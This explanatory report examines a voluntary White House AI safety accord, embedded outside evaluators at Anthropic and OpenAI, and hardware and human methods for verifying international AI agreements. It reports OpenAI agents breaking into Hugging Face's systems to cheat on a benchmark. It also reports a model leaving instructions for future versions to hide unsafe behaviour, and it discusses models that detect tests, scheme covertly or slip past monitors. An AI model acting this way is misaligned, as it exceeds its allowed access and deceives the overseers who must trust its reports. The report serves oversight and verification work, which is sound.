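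An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls work. The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that it also does not set the auditor's qualifications, standards of independence or reporting requirements, or require anyone to publish the results. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope narrow enough to exclude the main risks.

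Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors because careful ones can otherwise lose work to careless ones. The auditor who wrote it might gain from stricter rules, as Desai's firm would, but the gaps that Desai and the auditor describe are easy to confirm from the text. Who the evaluators are and what they get to see matter at least as much as how the clause defines them.

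Under the accord, an independent board committee will oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Mondaq notes that this moves responsibility for safety from the technology department to directors, who can overrule managers eager to release a model. The accord does not specify how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. It is also unclear which board should form the committee for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

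The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could fill many of these gaps. The accord gave no date for setting these standards or for any of the four layers.

### The December milestones, word by word

The administration's AI task force set some deadlines on 3 December 2026, when its members met the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor, which said they were for "four central goals" of a nonbinding accord. The table compares each milestone in the White House statement with the least a company could do to meet it.

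| Milestone | Date | The least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team and external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Appointing a team and signing a contract with an auditor |
| "Roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Announcing a plan, however distant its dates |
| "Minimum internal standards" for controls | 31 January 2027 | Adopting a document that the company wrote itself |
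| Meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Trying to hold one |

Under the wording that CNA quotes, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for the first audit. The September text called the auditor independent, but this wording does not. The auditor's job has also changed from assessing whether controls work to monitoring "model safety", which is broader and even harder to define. The wording may just be loose drafting, but a company that wanted an easier audit could rely on it.

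In September the companies promised to implement technical controls. They have now agreed to announce, by a deadline, when they will do so. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, has the fullest quotation of this passage, including the call for "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls".

The controls were originally to monitor both the capabilities of models and their alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends), but the December passage mentions only alignment. It also refers to models that access systems in "unexpected" ways, where the accord's word was "unintended". A developer that had foreseen a possible break-out could argue that the event was not unexpected.

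The signatories "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards, the firmest wording in the statement. But *internal* seems to let each company write its own standards, and the statement doesn't define the minimum. Oddly, auditors are due a month before the standards against which they would presumably measure the controls. An auditor that used that month to help write the standards would then be assessing its own work, one of the conflicts that Desai describes.

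Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord. Because of the word "aim", a company that tries to hold the meeting in time but fails has still kept its promise. No other milestone provides for a review of compliance with the accord as a whole.

The milestones are still an improvement. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas in October the companies had no deadline for choosing one. The companies don't have to answer, however, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalty for missing a date.

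### Rewriting one clause

The auditor clause would be much easier to check if it read like this:

> By 31 January 2027 the company will publish a list of its safety controls and what each must achieve. By 31 March 2027, and every six months after that, its head of safety will obtain an outside assessor's written assessment of every control on the list. The assessor must not have helped design the controls and must disclose any other income from the company. Within 30 days of receiving each assessment, the company will publish the assessor's name, the controls tested, the controls left out, and every failure with a date for its repair. The company may black out details that would help an attacker but must mark each redaction.

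The dates are illustrative, and the rules on conflicts of interest and scope follow Desai's proposals. The published list replaces "operating as intended" with aims that others can read and criticise. The head of safety is responsible, and the evidence is a public document. If nothing has appeared by 30 April 2027, anyone can see that the company has missed a deadline. The clause does not prescribe how the assessor should test a control, so methods can change as models change.

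A reader of the published summary still can't tell whether the assessor saw enough to reach a sound judgement. A company could also keep its list short or its aims modest, but readers would at least see a short list, and critics could compare it with the other five companies' lists.

### The case for vague wording

Vague wording makes an agreement quicker to sign. Six competitors signed a one-page accord on the day of a White House meeting. They might have needed months to agree on what makes an auditor independent, and some might have dropped out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Hindustan Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. All six companies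 took part in the meeting that set the first dates about nine weeks later.

Loose wording also lets the parties adjust as they learn. Mondaq's commentary argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, and that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

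These are good reasons to leave the method of testing open, but much weaker reasons to leave out the responsible person, the date and the evidence. A deadline for publishing a report does not become obsolete when a better model appears. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the main text short and putting such details in an appendix or a supporting document. The signatories could have added one in September, or promised to add one by a fixed date.

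Vagueness also hurts companies that intend to comply. A company that publishes no audit report may have ignored its duty, or it may have correctly read the accord as not requiring publication. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a company that kept its word has no agreed way to prove it.

Precise wording makes it easier to establish that a promise has been broken, which a court, a customer or a rival would have to do before acting on the breach. But a precise promise is still voluntary, and some critics doubt that better wording would be enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

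The more serious problem with precision is that the duties that are easiest to check often require the least. Anyone could confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but signing the contract does not make its models safer. If drafters kept only what they could check, they would have to drop the accord's most important promise, that models will not hack into other systems. It is better to keep that promise and attach duties with deadlines to it. A company that met every deadline would then still have to explain itself if one of its models broke into a hospital's network.

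## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company that hires an auditor to satisfy the White House accord still decides what the auditor may examine. Until recently, most outside evaluators saw little more than a finished model.

### Models, controls and continuing access

Outsiders who test a *finished model* receive it shortly before release and measure what it can do and how it behaves. METR began with this kind of work when, as part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the centre's caveat that a reliable judgement would require evaluators to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further) themselves.

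An *audit of controls* examines the company's protections and procedures. An auditor might check who can copy the model weights, whether monitoring software covers every internal use of a model, and who responds to an alarm. The accord's auditor clause calls for this kind of check. A review of a company's safety argument is similar. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low, using drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied.

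An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators may also test models and audit controls, but they can follow up on what they find. If a training log looks odd, they can ask the engineer who ran the training about it and then look at the next log.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The break-in happened during internal use, so a pre-release test of the finished model would have come too late.

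Such a test might also have missed the behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the ChatGPT setup that customers use. Suppose agents attack other systems in 30% of runs under the internal setup and 0.3% under the public one. A tester who ran the public version 100 times would have only a 26% chance of seeing an attack.

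Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only a model's final version is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The third reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well only when it recognises a test.

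According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

Apollo stands to gain from this argument, because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and now is one. Its argument about final testing is still sound. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and did not prevent it.

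The investigation afterwards also had limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. People who already knew OpenAI's systems could have started sooner and read more of the material themselves.

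### What a credible evaluation needs

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Apollo adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Outside evaluators' access has to cover how a company makes a model as well as the finished model. Apollo has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs. METR wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same question.

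Such access exposes secrets on both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have material to protect, such as unpublished test questions. A developer that saw the questions could train its model on the answers. Developers also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

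Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test is misleading. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that assessing an agent means examining everything it did, because it may have reached the right result by a shortcut. This is expensive. Testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in model usage.

An evaluator that relies on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic's standard, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

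An evaluator's freedom to publish includes the freedom to describe what it could not see. If a company withholds half of the relevant logs, "we found no problem" means much less, and readers can take this into account only if the evaluator is allowed to tell them.

The last requirement is that someone with the power to delay a release or stop a training run receives the findings and responds to them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. An evaluator's warning therefore has an effect only if the company acts on it through those processes.

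### One promise and two arrangements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, as the first step in a larger plan to slow development. The evaluators would verify that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

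The companies then had to negotiate terms. Reuters reported in mid-October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* said Anthropic later became more flexible.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also described three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in that tier.

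SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

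OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

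The table compares the most extensive arrangement at Anthropic with those at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices; customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer, for agreed models and periods | One specific task each, with a second METR assessment agreed in outline |
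| Staff | Six | Six | Not reported |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Transluce may speak only to approved researchers |
| Duration | "Ongoing" under Amodei's pledge | Four months | A first phase of unreported length |
| Funding | METR takes no money from the large developers but gets free use of their models | Not reported | METR as at left; others not reported |
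| Redaction | Only narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions limit them | Findings after redaction; Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

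Anthropic's programme is less advanced than METR's role alone suggests, because the other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Even METR normally cannot see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. As a partial safeguard, METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

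### Did OpenAI match the pledge?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. OpenAI said its pilot programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks it may well do so, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more access later.

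Apollo's team cannot talk to OpenAI staff as freely as an employee could. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

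Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to those messages matters because assessors can request a document only if they know it exists.

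OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The assessors can examine source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, which testers of a finished model rarely see.

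These terms plausibly comply with the accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. They do not match the pledge, because Apollo, unlike an employee, needs a list of approved colleagues and loses its access after four months. The fairest way to test OpenAI's explanation will be to see whether the next agreements remove some of these limits.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

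METR had already tested similar publication rights in another project at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model usage. Anthropic describes this work as separate from the embedded programme.

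METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges this and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

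Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but an outsider cannot tell which redactions it justifies and which only protect Anthropic's business.

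METR could still tell the public something that only an insider would have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

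That finding had no automatic consequence. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety framework (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the framework. METR could publicly challenge Anthropic's reading of its own rule, but Anthropic kept the final decision.

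### Objections to the evaluators

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. METR's study of research speed took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question, so six people working all year could examine at most eleven questions of that size. An evaluator can choose fewer questions and name the ones it left out. Using AI agents to read more would also help, but the Hugging Face investigators found that their agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong.

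Others object that the evaluators are too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied. METR replies that it takes no funding from the large developers. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it can criticise the company. But a published disagreement cannot rule out the possibility that social ties affect which questions METR thinks to ask.

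Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is a poor fit by Anthropic's own standard of financial independence. Anthropic says that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

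Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. One reply is that outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access and would suspect that the evaluators had found something. The risk of suspicion deters an abrupt expulsion better than it deters a narrower contract next time. An evaluator that hopes for renewal may also soften its criticism without being asked. A fixed term that the company cannot cut short would help, particularly if both sides had to publish their reasons for not renewing the contract.

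Employees can lose access to evaluators too. OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Two former employees link the dismissals to contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information. Apollo must also involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee makes contact, so someone with a complaint about the company cannot count on confidentiality.

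### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Both work inside a company because it understands its own risks better than any outsider, and the public may bear the losses if it misjudges them.

Bank examiners differ from outside evaluators at AI companies mainly in their power. In the United States, bank examiners work for public agencies, and the law entitles them to see a bank's records. The bank does not pick the individual examiners, cannot send them away, and may face legal orders if it ignores what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see. Krell adds that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process.

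METR, an outside AI evaluator, can publish its findings and object to redactions, while bank supervisors generally keep examination reports confidential. METR's influence comes mostly from what it can tell the public, so redactions weaken it more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner, who can order a bank to change.

The funding of bank supervision also suggests a remedy for AI. The agency that supervises American national banks gets most of its income from fees on those banks, which do not negotiate the fees with their examiners. A national bank can still look for a gentler supervisor by converting to a state charter. AI developers could pay into a single common fund that chose and paid the evaluators. This would leave them no gentler examiner to switch to and remove much of the problem with Accenture's contract.

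Overseers with authority may still fail to act in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

### Confirming or refuting a safety claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around trying to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. This gives a small team a defined job and helps readers see what the team left out. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the idea to *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It argues that to continue safely, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence. Apollo is now assessing versions of these claims at OpenAI.

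The first claim is that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. Evaluators can examine the training tasks, the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. If the model hid a failure from a monitor and got a high reward, that is evidence against the claim.

The second is that the model does not subvert its developers in strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Evaluators can run their own tests on intermediate versions of the model as well as the latest one. Good results are weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested.

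The third claim is that the model never attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute it, but confirming it is much harder. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contains one. If the company has run ten million sessions, nearly 10,000 of them could still contain an attempt.

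The fourth claim is that the company would detect the reasoning behind any subversion. The other claims depend on it. If evaluators recognise only half of the attempts in the sessions they read, the limit in the last example doubles to almost 20,000. Evaluators should therefore test detection early, for instance by planting known examples of subversion and counting how many the monitors catch.

Evaluators also have to allow for evidence they could not get when they reach a verdict. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. If the missing material includes the logs of one internal system, an honest report would leave the third claim unresolved for that system, even if Apollo found nothing wrong elsewhere. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it could not assess.

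The main weakness of this design is that evaluators may overlook dangers that no claim mentions. A team that confirms all four claims has learned little about whether a criminal could use the model to build a weapon. Open-ended access like METR's at Anthropic is better for finding such dangers, while Apollo's method is better for settling a specific dispute. A developer could use both by letting one team look for new problems, then turning its findings into claims for another team to test.

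The developer also has to decide in advance what it will do if evaluators refute one of its claims. For example, if they find that a model attempted subversion during internal use, the safety framework could require the developer to suspend that use until the board has reviewed the evidence. Without such a rule, the managers who want to keep using the model would decide how much the finding matters.

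## Verifying an agreement between rival governments

METR can read Anthropic's internal documents because Anthropic invited it to. A government is much less likely to give a rival's inspectors similar access to its leading developers, since the inspectors could steal model weights or military secrets. No court can order the government to grant that access.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a country may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement on AI, so the others need ways to check its conduct. If one country stops training larger models while its rival secretly continues, it falls behind and gains little safety, because the rival can still build a dangerous system. Reliable checks deter cheating and reassure a government that would race only out of fear.

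### Why most proposals start from chips

An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, sellers can deny it to a buyer, and anyone with the records can measure it in operations performed.

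Few companies make AI hardware. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new AI chips as they are made.

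Some laws already set requirements based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of checking them. Relying on self-reported figures may be tolerable when a regulator can fine the company, but not between rival governments.

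Computing power is also only a proxy for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations does not prove that the limit was right.

### Three ways to break the same agreement

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and one country declares twenty data centres. It could break the treaty at an undeclared twenty-first site. It could also run banned training at a declared site and either leave it off the list of jobs or list it as answering customers' questions.

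A verifier therefore has to check that it knows about all the relevant chips, that the operator has declared all the workloads on them, and that the declarations are true. A *declared workload* is a computation that a data-centre operator has reported to the verifier. Checking that a declaration is true can mean establishing first that the reported computation really produced the model, and then that the model has the properties the treaty requires, such as a low score on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons.

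Good answers to two of these questions are of little use without the third. For example, inspectors who audit twenty data centres perfectly still learn nothing about a twenty-first.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Their analysis covers agreements on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. They think each layer could be enough to verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, and that combining layers would compensate for weaknesses in any one. The table summarises their assessment and explains some of the limits in more detail.

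| Layer | What it observes | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Protected records of what a chip ran | Activity on chips that lack the features | Basic versions are on sale; treaty-grade versions need research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work on chips without a tap | Needs research and new devices |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The content of a computation, unless the verifier also re-runs samples | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers for the re-runs |
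| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | That silence means compliance | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | That a consistent account is true | Usable now; lie detection is unreliable |
| National intelligence | Communications, purchases and human sources | Proof that a third country can check for itself | In use |

Security features in chips could eventually verify an agreement with the smallest margin of error. *Secure boot* makes a chip start only with approved software. *Confidential computing* seals a workload off from the machine's owner and can produce a signed report of what ran. Nvidia's H100 chip has both, but Ansari notes that current versions of confidential computing do not cover workloads spread over many chips, which include all frontier training. Each government would also have to trust the chip's designer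 and manufacturer. Chinese inspectors have little reason to accept a report from an American chip if they cannot rule out a hidden flaw in the chip.

Network taps and sensors are separate devices, so states could add at least some versions to chips already in use. Sensors support a method called *compute accounting*. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator's declared workloads account for 97% of these, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the workloads to confirm they are real. This leaves 216,000 chip-hours unexplained each month. A banned training run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take about 23 months if it used only the unexplained hours. Power meters can reduce the unexplained hours further by showing when the chips were idle.

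To re-run a workload, the verifier needs the operator's code and data, which the operator wants to protect. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The check would run inside the cluster, and only the result would leave it. Nobody has built a cluster for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open problems.

The layers that depend on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people it falls to 18%, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Rewards might raise the odds. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests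 copying the US financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state would need protection more than money, so Scher also proposes offering asylum to them and their families.

Intelligence agencies can start checking a rival's compliance without its permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each party to use its own means of observation and forbade the other to interfere with them. But a government that learns of a secret project from an agent inside it may be unable to show anyone the evidence without endangering the agent.

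Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They recommend limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any penalty.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Any monitoring device has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The verifier fears that the operator has tampered with it, and the operator fears that it is a spying tool. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does not need a processor that both sides trust.

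A device sits on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data is. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints and asks the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where the two sides can test whether the declared computation produces it. If the operator has changed its records, they will not match the old fingerprints.

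Each side supplies some of the components and can watch what the other's components do. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a cable, so both sides receive a copy of the signal and neither can change the other's. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, which prevents either from choosing the result.

This design has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of it at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They argue that existing network equipment can handle such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

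The device also records only what crosses the boundary. It would make it hard to get out the results of a secret computation, but would not directly reveal a computation whose results stayed inside. It cannot yet guarantee that a model's ordinary output contains nothing hidden. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They think the main remedy is to make computation more exactly repeatable. Inspectors would also have to make sure the site has no other connection to the outside.

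### Recognising a workload by its electric current

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it is training a model than when it is answering questions. Researchers have used labelled examples to teach a classifier to tell the two apart. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites two such studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, with accuracies of 97% and 98%. But detection fell as low as 43% for one kind of disguised training that the classifier had not seen.

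Kimpson's method instead has the verifier first record the permitted work on the operator's own chip, then flag anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The system examined the recording in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked unfamiliar.

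On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting about five seconds to four minutes among the permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that could be scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That failure is easy to notice. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on legitimate work. Testing the monitor with known training exposes only some of these failures. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adapts.

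The experiment does not show what would happen in a real data centre. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which should indicate a large training run rather than random errors.

### What governments could use now

Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Governments can already use physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud providers' billing records and export controls. Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches still need research, although they are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop,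 and another four years before enough chips have them. A programme that started today would therefore take five and a half to eight years, which is longer than the five-year pause that Plan A proposes.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. The host government would have to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings, which is politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement at short notice if they wanted to badly enough.

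Governments could practise verification on export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are and who uses them. One is to measure how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Another is to ask a customer at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, but neither has yet been used routinely in export enforcement, and neither reveals what a chip is computing.

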